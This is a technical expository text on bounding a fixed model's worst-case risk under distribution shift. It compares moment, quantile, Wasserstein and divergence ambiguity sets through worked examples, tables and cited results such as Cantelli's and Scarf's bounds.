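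$$q(x)=0.045\left(x-\tfrac{10}{3}\right)^2.$$

It touches the loss at 10/3, where both are 0, and at 10, where both are 2. Its expectation is 0.50. A distribution with probability 3/4 at 10/3 and 1/4 at 10 attains this value. The lower limit of 0 has no effect, which agrees with Das and colleagues' version of Scarf's bound for non-negative demand. That version differs from the formula above only for thresholds below 3.33.

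| Loss | Nominal | Mean only, range 0 to 10 | Mean and variance, range 0 to 10 | Mean and variance, no range | Bounded moments, range 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The input itself | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.58 |
| The event that the input is at least 9.5 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| The excess over 8 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The last column uses Delage and Ye's conditions with $\gamma_1=0.04$ and $\gamma_2=1.2$, which let the mean move by up to a fifth of a standard deviation and the average squared distance from 5 rise by up to a fifth. These small allowances raise the bound on the event from 0.29 to 0.39.

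These bounds are finite even without a limit on the range of inputs, although the bound for a loss that grew with the cube of the input would be infinite. The set also contains very favourable distributions alongside the bad ones. For example, if half of the cases lie at 2.11 and half at 7.89, the mean and variance are the same as before, but the model that fails on inputs of 9.5 or more never fails.

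Cantelli's formula is not always tight when the input has a bounded range. In the running example, where the range is 0 to 10, this affects failure thresholds below 6.67. For a threshold of 6, the two-point distribution that attains Cantelli's bound would have its lower point at $-3.33$, outside the range. The formula gives 0.89, while the worst case within the range is 0.78. *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making* (2020) credits De Schepper and Heijnen (1995) with the tight bound for a known mean, variance and bounded range.

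### Other measures of spread and higher moments

*Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making* replaces the variance with the mean absolute deviation, the average distance from the mean. This is 2.5 for the nominal distribution in the running example. The total distances above and below the mean are equal, so cases above the mean of 5 contribute half of this, 1.25. Cases at 9.5 or above are at least 4.5 above the mean, so they can make up at most $1.25/4.5\approx0.28$ of all cases.

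That is only slightly lower than Cantelli's bound, but many more distributions attain it. A share of 0.28 of the cases has to lie at 9.5, and the rest can have any distribution between 0 and 5 with an average of 3.27. The paper notes that, in general, infinitely many distributions attain its tail bounds, including partly continuous ones, and not just one pathological example. However, the bound here still requires the concentration at 9.5, which is the less plausible part.

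Another advantage of the mean absolute deviation is that a single three-point distribution is the worst case for every convex loss, meaning every loss whose slope never falls as the input rises. Kuhn and colleagues describe this result by Ben-Tal and Hochman. In this example, the distribution has probability 1/4 at 0, 1/2 at 5 and 1/4 at 10, which gives an expected excess over 8 of 0.50. If the variance is known instead, the worst distribution depends on the threshold.

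A long upper tail and a long lower tail can also give the same variance. *Asymmetry and Ambiguity in Newsvendor Models* adds the semivariance, the part of the variance that comes from one side of the mean, and shows that a three-point distribution is then the worst case for a seller with uncertain demand. In the running example, each side contributes half the variance. If the evaluator also fixes this split, the bound on the event drops from 0.29 to 0.21 and the bound on the excess from 0.50 to 0.33. The worst distribution for the event has probability 0.21 at each of 0.5 and 9.5 and the rest at 5. In the paper's experiments with automotive spare parts data, models with this kind of information outperformed models that used only covariance.

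Further moments also tighten the bounds, since the dual can then use a polynomial of higher degree. Fixing the first four moments of the uniform distribution lowers the bound on the event to 0.17, and fixing the first six lowers it to 0.13, which is still more than twice the nominal probability of 0.05. The calculations also get harder. Das and colleagues note that the tight bounds on the expected excess with three or four moments involve roots of cubic and quartic equations, and that beyond this researchers generally rely on semidefinite programs, a type of convex optimization problem.

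High moments are also hard to estimate, because they depend mostly on the largest values. For the uniform distribution from 0 to 10, the top tenth of cases contributes 69% of the tenth moment.

### Distributions that share every moment

When the input has no upper limit, even knowing every moment of its distribution exactly may not determine its quantiles. Cristi, Russo and Zhang (2026), in *Moment Ambiguity and the Limits of Robust Stochastic Optimization*, construct pairs of distributions that agree on every moment but whose quantiles differ by an arbitrarily large factor.

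They begin with a finite version. Take $k$ different points $x_0<x_1<\dots<x_{k-1}$ and give each the weight

$$a_i=\prod_{j\ne i}\frac{1}{x_i-x_j}.$$

These weights satisfy $\sum_i a_ix_i^s=0$ for every power $s$ from 0 to $k-2$, and their signs alternate from one point to the next. The equation for $s=0$ means that the positive weights and the absolute values of the negative weights have the same total. Dividing by this total gives two probability distributions, one from each group. The remaining equations make the two distributions agree on all moments up to $k-2$, although they have no point in common.

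Four evenly spaced points in the running example, at 0, 10/3, 20/3 and 10, have weights in the ratio $-1:3:-3:1$. The positive weights put probability 3/4 at 10/3 and 1/4 at 10, which is the worst distribution for the expected excess over 8. The negative weights give its mirror image, with probability 1/4 at 0 and 3/4 at 20/3. Both distributions have mean 5 and variance 25/3, but the first has a median of 3.33 and an expected excess of 0.50, while the second has a median of 6.67 and an expected excess of 0.

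Cristi and colleagues then extend the construction to infinitely many points. The points have to spread out extremely fast, so that the weights shrink quickly enough for every moment to remain finite. The result for quantiles is that for any level $\beta$ from 0.5 up to but not including 1, and any whole number $B\ge3$, there are two distributions on the non-negative numbers with identical moments and

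$$Q_\mu(\beta)=B,\qquad Q_\nu(\beta)=1.$$

For example, one can make the 95% quantiles of the two distributions, $\mu$ and $\nu$, differ by a factor of 1,000 by putting about 97.6% of $\nu$'s probability at 1 and almost all of $\mu$'s at 1,000. A model that fails on inputs of 1,000 or more would then fail on every case under $\mu$ and on about 2.4% under $\nu$. An evaluator could not determine from any list of moments which failure rate to expect.

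The moments agree only because the distributions put small probabilities on enormous values. In this example, the next point of $\nu$ is 41,000, and the next point of $\mu$ is 41,000 to the power of 1,000, which has more than 4,600 digits and is far larger than any age, price or sensor reading.

If the input has a bounded range, the full sequence of moments determines the distribution. Polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval as closely as desired, so two distributions with the same moments give every continuous function the same expectation and must be identical. The result about quantiles therefore doesn't apply to the running example or to any other input with a bounded range, but it does rule out the general claim that enough moments always determine the tail.

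The finite construction matters more in practice, because an evaluator never has more than a few moments. It works on any range, and with enough points it produces two different distributions that agree on as many moments as one chooses. The only exceptions are moment values at the limits of what is possible, such as the variance of 25 mentioned above.

### Reasons to use moments anyway

The best reason to use moment sets when a model has several inputs is that they can constrain covariance. Separate quantiles for each input do not directly limit how often two inputs are high together. Suppose a model fails when the average of two inputs reaches 9.5, and each input has mean 5 and variance 25/3. If the evaluator knows nothing about the inputs' correlation, the worst-case failure probability is 0.29, the same as with a single input. If the inputs are uncorrelated, it is 0.17, and if their correlation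 is $-0.5$, it is 0.09.

These figures come directly from Cantelli's inequality, because the average of the two inputs has a known mean and variance. Kuhn and colleagues report Popescu's 2007 result that, for any weighted sum of inputs without range limits, using only the sum's mean and variance gives the same worst case as using the means and covariances of all the inputs. They also give Marshall and Olkin's bound on the probability of any closed convex failure region, which is $1/(1+\Delta^2)$, where $\Delta$ is the shortest distance from the mean to the region after rescaling the inputs so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1. For other losses, finding the worst case usually requires a semidefinite program.

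Moments may also be all that is available. *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* attributes much of the interest in such sets to the observation that only the mean and covariance matrix can reasonably be extracted from financial time series. Medical papers often report the mean and standard deviation of their patients' ages. These figures are easy to combine. If two hospitals have equal numbers of patients and mean ages of 50 and 70, the combined mean is 60, and the combined variance is the average of their variances plus 100. Median ages of 50 and 70 would show only that the combined median lies between them.

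The remaining defence of moment sets is that an implausible worst-case distribution can still lead to a good decision, as Das and colleagues argue for Scarf's order. The two-point worst case changes with the order, but Scarf's order is also optimal for a single fixed heavy-tailed demand distribution, which reproduces the whole curve of worst-case expected shortages. This distribution is continuous except for a point mass at zero and has infinite variance, so it lies outside the moment set.

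In their experiments, they mixed a small heavy-tailed component into exponential or lognormal demand and looked at sellers who accept only a small chance of running out of stock. The robust order did better than the order optimal for the original demand. They also cite less favourable evidence from Wang, Glynn and Ye, who found larger differences between Scarf's order and the best order when demand was exponential.

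Knowing the moments of demand also doesn't guarantee a good decision. Cristi and colleagues prove that for any positive fraction, there are two demand distributions with identical moments such that every order earns less than that fraction of the best possible profit under at least one of them. Choosing the order at random doesn't help. Their examples again rely on extreme values, so they don't give a reason to distrust Scarf's order for ordinary demand, but the case for using it depends on what demand is actually like.

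For a fixed model, the defence applies mainly when the evaluation is used to choose between options, such as two models or two operating thresholds, because a moment bound could rank them sensibly even if its two-point distribution never occurs. The defence does little to justify the figure of 0.29 itself, which is reached only if 29% of all cases fall exactly at the point where the model starts to fail.

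## Sets defined by Wasserstein distance

A Wasserstein ball limits how far cases may move from the nominal distribution. If cases in the running example may move by 0.2 on average, the mean can rise from 5 to 5.2, and the expected excess over 8 can rise from 0.2 to 0.4. The model that fails at 9.5 and above can fail on 25% of cases instead of 5%.

### Couplings, ground cost and order

A coupling describes one way to turn one distribution into another, and there are usually many. It is a joint distribution of two inputs, $X$ and $Z$, in which $X$ taken alone follows the nominal distribution $P_0$ and $Z$ taken alone follows the new distribution $P$. Kuhn and colleagues picture the two distributions as piles of sand. The coupling specifies how much of the sand at each starting point goes to each destination.

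The ground cost $c(x,z)$ is the price of moving one unit of probability from $x$ to $z$. The Wasserstein distance of order $p$ uses the distance between $x$ and $z$ raised to the power $p$, averages it over the cheapest coupling, and takes the $p$-th root so that the result has the same units as the input:

$$W_p(P,P_0)=\inf_{\text{couplings}}\big(\mathbb{E}\,|X-Z|^p\big)^{1/p},\qquad 1\le p<\infty.$$

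The Wasserstein ball of radius $r$ contains every distribution $P$ with $W_p(P,P_0)\le r$.

Two couplings of the same distributions can give very different values. Suppose the lowest 2% of cases in the running example disappear and the same number of new cases arrive at 10. One coupling moves only the lowest 2%, by an average of 9.9. Another moves every case up by 0.2, stopping at 10, and produces the same distribution. With order 1, both give 0.198. With order 2, the first gives about 1.4 and the second about 0.2, so the Wasserstein distance is about 0.2. This distance depends only on the two distributions, not on what happened to the individual cases.

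A higher order gives long moves more weight. If the input had no upper limit and the top 1% of cases rose by 20, the distance would be 0.2 with order 1 but 2 with order 2. If every case rose by 0.2, the distance would be 0.2 with any order. Kuhn and colleagues show that the distance never falls as the order rises, so a ball of higher order lies inside every ball of lower order with the same radius.

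Changing the ground cost changes the ambiguity set. A cost of 1 for every move, however short, gives the total variation distance, and an infinite cost rules out a move. The cost can also be asymmetric, so an evaluator who expects inputs to rise can give upward moves a lower cost than downward ones.

### The dual puts a price on transport

Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, reduce the search for the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball to a search over one number, $\lambda$. For order 1 the result is

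$$R=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda r+\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\Big[\sup_z\big(\ell(z)-\lambda|z-X|\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of distance, and $\lambda r$ is the penalty for the full allowed transport distance $r$. For a case that starts at $X$, the supremum is taken over all points $z$ of the loss $\ell(z)$ minus $\lambda$ times the distance from $X$ to $z$. It is never less than the original loss, because staying at $X$ incurs no penalty. The expectation averages these suprema over the nominal distribution. For a finite test set, this means a separate search for each test case, followed by an ordinary average.

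Any price gives a valid upper bound. If a coupling moves cases by at most $r$ on average, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(Z)]=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Z)-\lambda|Z-X|\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}|Z-X|\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\Big[\sup_z\big(\ell(z)-\lambda|z-X|\big)\Big]+\lambda r.$$

Blanchet and Murthy prove that the lowest of these bounds equals the worst-case risk for any positive radius if the loss takes the higher value wherever it jumps. The event "at least 9.5" meets this condition because the model fails at exactly 9.5. For a higher order $p$, $|z-X|^p$ replaces the distance and $r^p$ replaces the radius.

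Consider a test set with inputs 2, 5, 8 and 9, a model that fails from 9.5 upwards, and a radius of 0.2. The penalty per unit of distance that gives the lowest bound is $2/3$. With this penalty, moving the case at 9 to 9.5 adds a loss of 1 and a penalty of $1/3$, a net gain of $2/3$. Moving the case at 8 to 9.5 adds a penalty of exactly 1, so the net gain is zero, and the other two cases are too far away to produce a gain. The bound is $\tfrac23\times0.2+\tfrac14\times\tfrac23=0.30$.

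The worst distribution moves all of the probability at 9, which uses 0.125 of the budget, and a fifth of the probability at 8, which uses the remaining 0.075. This is normal for a finite test set, because the budget usually runs out partway through a case. The optimal multiplier on the budget is the rate at which the bound grows with the radius, so raising the radius from 0.2 to 0.21 would add about $0.01\times2/3$, or 0.007. If the optimal multiplier is zero, the budget is large enough to move every case to the point of highest loss.

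The worst-case risk is infinite if the loss grows faster than the ground cost. For example, if the input is unbounded, a squared loss has infinite worst-case risk under the Wasserstein distance of order 1, however small the radius, because moving a tiny share of cases far enough can raise the average loss without limit while staying within the radius. With order 2, the worst-case risk is finite.

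### Nominal risk plus radius times Lipschitz constant

A loss has Lipschitz constant $L$ if $L$ is the smallest number for which $|\ell(z)-\ell(x)|\le L|z-x|$ for all $x$ and $z$. On a line, this is its steepest slope. If the price of transport is $L$, no move can gain more than it costs, so every case may as well stay where it is. The supremum in the dual is then simply $\ell(X)$, which gives

$$R\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell(X)]+rL.$$

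This bound is easy to compute and holds for every order, because the balls of higher order lie inside the ball of order 1. Kuhn and colleagues prove that it is tight for order 1 if the loss is convex and the input has no range limit. Under these conditions, there is always a direction in which the slope of the loss reaches or approaches its steepest rate, $L$. If the slope approaches $L$ but never reaches it, no single distribution attains the bound, but a sequence of distributions approaches it by moving a smaller and smaller share of cases further and further. Getting very close to the bound may therefore require inputs that could never occur.

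The bound can be much too high if the steepest part of the loss covers only a short interval. Suppose the model's loss rises from 0 to 1 between 9.4 and 9.5 and is flat elsewhere. Its Lipschitz constant is 10 and its nominal expectation is 0.055, so the formula gives 2.055 at radius 0.2, although the loss never exceeds 1. The actual worst-case risk is 0.25. The bound is also too high for a neural network that is steep in a few places and nearly flat everywhere else.

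For higher orders, the corresponding formula applies to losses that are the $p$-th power of a Lipschitz function. Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, give it as

$$R=\Big(\big(\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell(X)]\big)^{1/p}+rL_p\Big)^p,$$

where $L_p$ is the Lipschitz constant of the $p$-th root of the loss. For the squared input with order 2 and radius 0.2, the root mean square rises from 5.77 to 5.97 if inputs above 10 are possible. The expected square then rises from 33.3 to 35.7.

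Zhang and colleagues also find that the simple additive form holds for higher orders when a model is trained with the check loss, which weights each unit of error by $\alpha$ when the outcome exceeds the prediction and by $1-\alpha$ when it falls short. If training can adjust the model's intercept, the worst-case risk is the nominal risk plus a constant times the radius. With a fixed intercept, this generally fails unless $\alpha$ is one half. An evaluator doesn't adjust the model, and so can't assume that this formula holds.

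### The running example with radius 0.2

| Loss | Nominal expectation | Order 1 | Order 2 | Infinite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The input itself | 5 | 5.20 | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| The event that the input is at least 9.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| The excess over 8 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

With order 1, the mean rises by the average distance moved if every move is upward. It doesn't matter which cases move, so many distributions attain the bound of 5.2.

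For the event, the cases just below the threshold have the shortest distance to move. Moving all cases between 7.5 and 9.5 up to 9.5 shifts 20% of cases by an average of 1, which uses up the budget of 0.2. The failure probability becomes 0.25, which is also the nominal probability of an input of at least 7.5. Blanchet and Murthy prove more generally that the worst-case probability of an event equals the nominal probability of a widened version of it, provided the budget doesn't run out partway through a group of cases at the same distance from the event.

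In this example, the bound on the event's probability is $0.05+\sqrt{r/5}$ until it reaches 1. Because the bound grows with the square root of the radius, even a very small ball has a noticeable effect. A radius of 0.002, a hundredth of the original, raises the bound from 0.05 to 0.07. The Lipschitz formula does not apply here because the loss jumps and so has no finite Lipschitz constant.

The excess over 8 is highest when all cases between 8 and 10 move to 10. This also affects 20% of cases and moves them by 1 on average. Each unit of movement adds one unit of loss, so the Lipschitz formula is tight and gives 0.40. At any larger radius, cases from below 8 must also move, and the part of their move below 8 adds no loss. With a radius of 0.8, for example, the worst-case excess is 0.80, while the Lipschitz formula gives 1.00.

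No single distribution is the worst for all three losses, unlike in the quantile set with a median of 5 and a 90% quantile of 9. The worst distribution for the event has an expected excess of 0.39, just below the maximum, but the worst distribution for the excess has a failure probability of only 0.20. Both put an implausibly large group of cases at one point, but they leave 80% of cases in place, whereas the worst distribution for a known mean and variance puts all cases at two points.

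With order 2, only cases within 1.06 of the threshold move, which lowers the bound on the event to 0.16. An evaluator can also combine limits. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) uses several transport costs, each with its own limit, and its dual has a separate multiplier for each. In the running example, limiting both the average distance and the average squared distance to 0.2 would give a bound of 0.23 on the event.

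### The gap between two quantile functions

For a single input, keeping the cases in order gives an optimal coupling. Suppose cases at 1 and 2 must move to 3 and 5. Moving 1 to 3 and 2 to 5 gives a total squared distance of $4+9=13$, while moving 1 to 5 and 2 to 3 gives $16+1=17$. For the Wasserstein distance of order 1, which uses unsquared distances, both plans total 5, so keeping the cases in order is still optimal.

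The case at level $a$ of the nominal distribution therefore moves from $Q_0(a)$ to $Q(a)$, and the distance becomes

$$W_p(P,P_0)=\left(\int_0^1|Q(a)-Q_0(a)|^p\,da\right)^{1/p}.$$

The Wasserstein distance of order 1 is the gap between the two quantile functions, averaged over all levels. It is also the area between the two distribution functions, as *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. For two samples of equal size, one can calculate it by sorting both and averaging the gaps between values of the same rank. *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* (2015) therefore relates the distance to the QQ plot, a graph of one distribution's quantiles against another's. This formula doesn't extend to several inputs, which have no single natural order.

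The formula makes the earlier results easy to check. In the worst distribution for the event, the quantile function is 9.5 at every level from 0.75 to 0.95 and unchanged elsewhere. The region between it and the nominal quantile function is a triangle with base 0.2, height 2 and area 0.2. For the excess, the same triangle lies between levels 0.8 and 1.

The ball limits only the average gap, so individual quantiles can move much further than the radius. With order 1 and radius 0.2, the median could rise from 5 to 7, but the other quantiles could not all rise by 2 as well. *Robust Lambda-quantiles and extremal distributions* (2024) derives the lowest and highest distribution functions that a Wasserstein ball allows at each value. These limits form a probability box, and using the box as the ambiguity set drops the limit on the average gap. In the running example, the distribution along the box's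 right-hand edge has a mean of 6.8, while the worst-case mean over the ball is 5.2.

### The infinite-order ball as a value band

The infinite-order distance depends only on the longest move, so for a single input it is the largest gap between the quantile functions:

$$W_\infty(P,P_0)=\sup_{0<a<1}|Q(a)-Q_0(a)|.$$

A distribution lies in the ball of radius $\delta$ exactly when each of its quantiles is within $\delta$ of the corresponding nominal quantile, so the ball is a value band of constant width around the complete nominal distribution. The ball fills this band because every nondecreasing function on the levels between 0 and 1 is, up to its values at jumps, the quantile function of some distribution. *Wasserstein barycenters on metric graphs* (2026) states this fact for right-continuous functions, while $Q$ as defined here is left-continuous.

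An infinite-order ball is therefore a quantile set with a constraint at every level. Constraining only a few levels with the same tolerance gives a larger set, which is why the value band around two quantiles had higher bounds than the band around the whole uniform distribution.

No such equivalence holds for a finite order, because the average gap can be small even if one quantile moves far. A ball of finite order around the uniform distribution contains distributions with a different median, however small its radius. A quantile set that fixes the median excludes these distributions but may admit others far outside the ball.

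The worst case over an infinite-order ball is also simple to calculate. Kuhn and colleagues show that it equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\Big[\sup_{|z-X|\le\delta}\ell(z)\Big]$$

when the range is bounded and the loss takes the higher value at its jumps. The evaluator finds the worst input within $\delta$ of each test case and averages the resulting losses. Developers perform the same search in adversarial training, where they train a model on inputs altered to mislead it. If the search misses the worst input for some cases, however, the average may fall below the worst-case risk and no longer provides an upper bound.

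If the loss never decreases with the input, the worst distribution moves every case up by $\delta$, or to the upper end of the range if that is closer, so no search is necessary. Each quantile of this distribution is at least as high as the same quantile of any other distribution in the ball, a relation called first-order stochastic dominance. Fu, Li and Zhang (2024) use this relation in *Distributionally Robust Newsvendor Under Stochastic Dominance with a Feature-Based Application* to derive explicit order quantities for a seller facing uncertain demand. Their results cover infinite-order Wasserstein balls and Lévy balls, the latter of which allow errors in both the values and the probability levels of the nominal distribution.

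### Divergence balls and new inputs

Unlike a Wasserstein distance, a divergence ignores how far apart outcomes are. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, for example, is the average, under the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability (or density) to the nominal one. It is infinite if the new distribution puts any probability where the nominal one has none. The distributions in a Kullback–Leibler ball around a test set can therefore reweight the recorded inputs but can't include new ones.

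Suppose the highest input in a test set is 9.4 and a model fails only on inputs of 9.5 or more. Its worst-case failure probability is then zero over a Kullback–Leibler ball of any size, whereas a Wasserstein ball of any positive radius allows some probability to move from 9.4 to 9.5. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that a Kullback–Leibler ball around a finite sample never contains the true distribution if that distribution is continuous, but a Wasserstein ball with a suitable radius can. This is because every distribution in the Kullback–Leibler ball gives positive probability to each recorded value, while a continuous distribution gives none to any single value.

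Some divergences, such as total variation (which also arises from a transport cost), allow new inputs. Kuhn and colleagues explain that these divergences depend on how much probability leaves the recorded inputs but not on where it goes. The worst distribution can therefore put all of this probability at the input with the highest loss, however far away.

Divergence balls also do not account for distance when the nominal distribution covers the whole range. A Kullback–Leibler ball of size 0.225 around the uniform distribution allows the event "at least 9.5" a probability of up to 0.25, as does the order-1 Wasserstein ball of radius 0.2. If the model instead fails only between 4.75 and 5.25, the nominal failure probability is still 0.05 and the Kullback–Leibler bound still 0.25, but the Wasserstein bound rises to 0.33 because cases can enter the failure region from both sides.

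Wasserstein sets allow inputs to move, so the evaluator has to know the loss at inputs that nobody has recorded. A fixed model's prediction at a new input is easy to compute, but the correct label there may be unknown. A Kullback–Leibler bound requires only the losses on the original test cases.

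## Which set gives the tighter bound

In the running example, each kind of set gives the lowest bound for one of the three losses. All three sets in the table contain the uniform distribution and keep the input between 0 and 10. Bold type marks the lowest bound in each row.

| Loss | Nominal expectation | Quantiles 5 and 9 | Mean 5, variance 25/3 | Order-1 ball, radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
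| The input itself | 5 | 7.1 | **5** | 5.20 |
| The event that the input is at least 9.5 | 0.05 | **0.10** | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| The excess over 8 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | **0.40** |

### How well the loss matches the constraints

The moment set fixes the mean, so it gives the exact answer when the loss is the input itself. It is also exact for the squared input, whose expectation stays at 33.3. Fixing the two quantiles instead would allow that expectation to reach 54.9.

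For the tail event, a 90% quantile of 9 means that at most a tenth of cases can lie above 9, wherever the others are. A mean and a variance limit the tail much less. Han and Liu (2025), in *Robust Λ-quantiles and extremal distributions*, give the highest $\alpha$-quantile that is possible with mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation of at most $\sigma$:

$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}}.$$

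If the mean and standard deviation are both 1, the 95% quantile could be as high as 5.36. It is about 2.6 for a normal or uniform distribution with those moments and about 3.0 for an exponential one.

The excess over 8 rises by at most one unit per unit of input, so moving cases by 0.2 on average can raise the average excess by at most 0.2. The quantile set gives a higher bound because it allows all the cases between 5 and 9 to be at 9.

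A small change in the loss can reverse the ranking. If the model fails at 8.9 and above instead of 9.5 and above, the bounds on its failure probability are 0.50 for the quantile set, 0.35 for the moment set and 0.31 for the Wasserstein ball. The quantile set now gives the highest bound, although the nominal probability has risen only from 0.05 to 0.11.

The Wasserstein ball also depends on the shape of the nominal distribution, whereas a moment set depends only on its moments. *Optimistic Distributionally Robust Optimization for Nonparametric Likelihood Approximation* (2019) illustrates this with two distributions that both have mean 0 and variance 1. One has probability 0.5 at each of −1 and 1. The other has probability 0.4 at each of −0.5 and 0.5, and 0.1 at each of −2 and 2. For a model that fails at 2 and above, the mean and variance bound the failure probability at 0.20 in both cases.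 An order-1 Wasserstein ball of radius 0.05 gives a bound of 0.05 around the first distribution and 0.13 around the second, which already has probability 0.1 at 2.

### A common yardstick

The ball's rank in the table depends on its radius, and 0.2 was an arbitrary choice. The quantile set gives a lower bound than the ball on the tail event when the radius exceeds 0.0125, on the excess when it exceeds 0.45, and on the mean when it exceeds 2.1. The moment set gives a lower bound than the ball on the tail event when the radius exceeds 0.29 and on the excess when it exceeds 0.31. If the radius were doubled to 0.4, the ball would therefore no longer give the lowest bound for any of the three losses.

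A ranking holds for every loss only if one set lies inside the other, because the smaller set can't have a higher worst-case risk. The quantile set with a median of 5 and a 90% quantile of 9 lies inside an order-1 ball of radius 2.1. To see this, compare the quantile functions of the nominal distribution and of any other distribution in the set. At levels between 0 and 0.5, both lie between 0 and 5. At levels between 0.5 and 0.9, both lie between 5 and 9, and above that, both lie between 9 and 10. The nominal cases are evenly spread within each interval, so the average gap in an interval is largest when the other distribution puts all its mass at one end. It then equals half the interval's width. Weighting these gaps by the interval masses gives

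$$W_1(P,P_0)\ \le\ \tfrac12\,(0.5\times5+0.4\times4+0.1\times1)=2.1.$$

If the nominal distribution is not uniform within the intervals, the same argument using the full interval widths gives a radius of 4.2. In the running example, any radius below 2.1 is too small, because the distribution with masses at 5, 9 and 10 has a mean of 7.1 and is therefore at least 2.1 from the nominal distribution.

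However, the ball of radius 0.2 is not inside the quantile set. If every case moves up by 0.2, with values capped at 10, the new distribution is in the ball but its median is 5.2, which the quantile set does not allow. Neither of the two sets in the first table contains the other, so which one gives the tighter bound depends on the loss.

The same calculation works for longer lists of quantiles. If the quantiles divide the uniform distribution into $m$ groups of equal mass, the smallest ball that contains the quantile set has radius $5/m$. Each pair in the next table gives the bound over the quantile set, then the bound over that ball.

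| Quantile set | Radius of the ball | The input itself | Event | Excess over 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiles 5 and 9 | 2.1 | 7.1 / 7.1 | 0.10 / 0.70 | 0.60 / 1.30 |
| 10 equal groups | 0.5 | 5.5 / 5.5 | 0.10 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.63 |
| 25 equal groups | 0.2 | 5.2 / 5.2 | 0.08 / 0.25 | 0.24 / 0.40 |
| 100 equal groups | 0.05 | 5.05 / 5.05 | 0.06 / 0.15 | 0.21 / 0.25 |

The bounds on the mean are equal because the quantile set's highest-mean distribution lies on the edge of the ball. For the event, the ball's bound is much higher because cases from several groups can move to 9.5. But matching the ball of radius 0.2 takes 24 quantiles, and the evaluator must assume that all 24 will hold at deployment.

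### How the sets shrink

If the test cases are independent samples from the deployment distribution, the radius a Wasserstein ball needs for a given confidence level shrinks as the sample grows, and the ball converges to that distribution.

A quantile set shrinks as the evaluator adds quantile levels. If the levels stay fixed, more data eventually stop helping, because the mean could still be 7.1 even if the evaluator knew the median and the 90% quantile exactly. A large sample does let the evaluator estimate more levels accurately.

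A set with a fixed list of moments has the same limitation. In the running example, the mean and variance are already exact, and the bounds on the event and the excess remain 0.29 and 0.50 however many cases the evaluator collects. Adding a few moments may not help much either. *Distributionally Robust Search* (2026) considers distributions on $n$ evenly spaced points. For two points $m$ and $m_0$ in the middle half of the grid, it constructs two distributions with the same first $k$ moments. One puts at least

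$$1-C\,\frac{k\,|m-m_0|}{n-1}$$

of its probability on $m$, and the other puts at least as much on $m_0$, where $C$ is a constant. On a long grid, two distributions can therefore share many moments and still have almost all their mass in different places.

When demand has no upper limit, a planner who must meet it with a given probability under every distribution with the known moments may have to build arbitrarily many times the capacity that the actual distribution requires. Cristi and colleagues show this using pairs of distributions with identical moments.

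Xu and Burer (2017), in *A Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Bound on the Expected Optimal Value*, tested how Wasserstein and moment bounds change as the sample grows. They wanted an upper bound on the expected optimal value of optimization problems with random inputs, such as finding the longest path through a project whose activities take uncertain amounts of time. The optimal value is a fixed function of the inputs, so it plays the same role as the loss of a fixed model.

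Xu and Burer ran 100 trials at each sample size, each with an order-2 Wasserstein ball around the sample. To choose the radius, they repeatedly split the data in two and looked for a radius at which the bound from one part was at least the average from the other in 90% of splits. The competing moment bound used the means and cross moments, which are the expected products of pairs of inputs. They supplied these moments exactly or estimated them from 100,000 draws, which favoured the moment bound. They also used 100,000 draws to simulate the true expected value.

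| Application | Random inputs | Sample sizes | Trials in which the Wasserstein bound was at least the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of three numbers | Three lognormal values | 10 to 1,280 | 97–100% |
| Completion time of a project | Seven activity times, truncated normal | 10 to 640 | 97–100% |
| Best contents of a knapsack | Values of four items, lognormal | 10 to 1,280 | 100% |

With small samples, the Wasserstein bound was weaker than the moment bound. As the sample grew, it tightened and came close to the true value in the first two applications, while the moment bound did not change. In the knapsack problem, the Wasserstein bound also became tighter than the moment bound, but Xu and Burer warn that it may never reach the true value, because they computed it from a relaxation that is not tight for this problem. Coverage was at least 97% against a target of 90%, which suggests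 that somewhat smaller radii would have been enough.

The moment bound stayed flat partly because the experiment gave it accurate moments from the start. The experiment also drew its samples from the same distribution whose expected value it bounded. Under distribution shift, the Wasserstein radius also has to cover the difference between the test data and the deployment data, so the ball can't safely shrink to a single distribution.

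### Adding one kind of constraint to another

An evaluator doesn't have to choose only one kind of set. The distributions that meet two sets of constraints form their intersection, which can't have a higher worst-case risk than either set alone. In the running example, the combined bounds are:

| Constraints | The input itself | Event | Excess over 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiles 5 and 9 | 7.1 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
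| The same quantiles and mean 5 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| The same quantiles, mean 5 and variance 25/3 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| The same quantiles and an order-1 ball of radius 0.2 | 5.20 | 0.10 | 0.37 |

Adding the mean makes the first bound exact but leaves the other two unchanged. The upper half of the cases can stay at their worst-case values because the lower half can move down to keep the mean fixed. For example, a distribution with probability 0.5 at 0.8, 0.4 at 9 and 0.1 at 10 has a mean of 5 and an expected excess of 0.60. Its variance is 17.7, so fixing the variance at 25/3 excludes it. The bound on the excess then falls to 0.38, below the bounds from the quantiles alone (0.60) and the moments alone (0.50).

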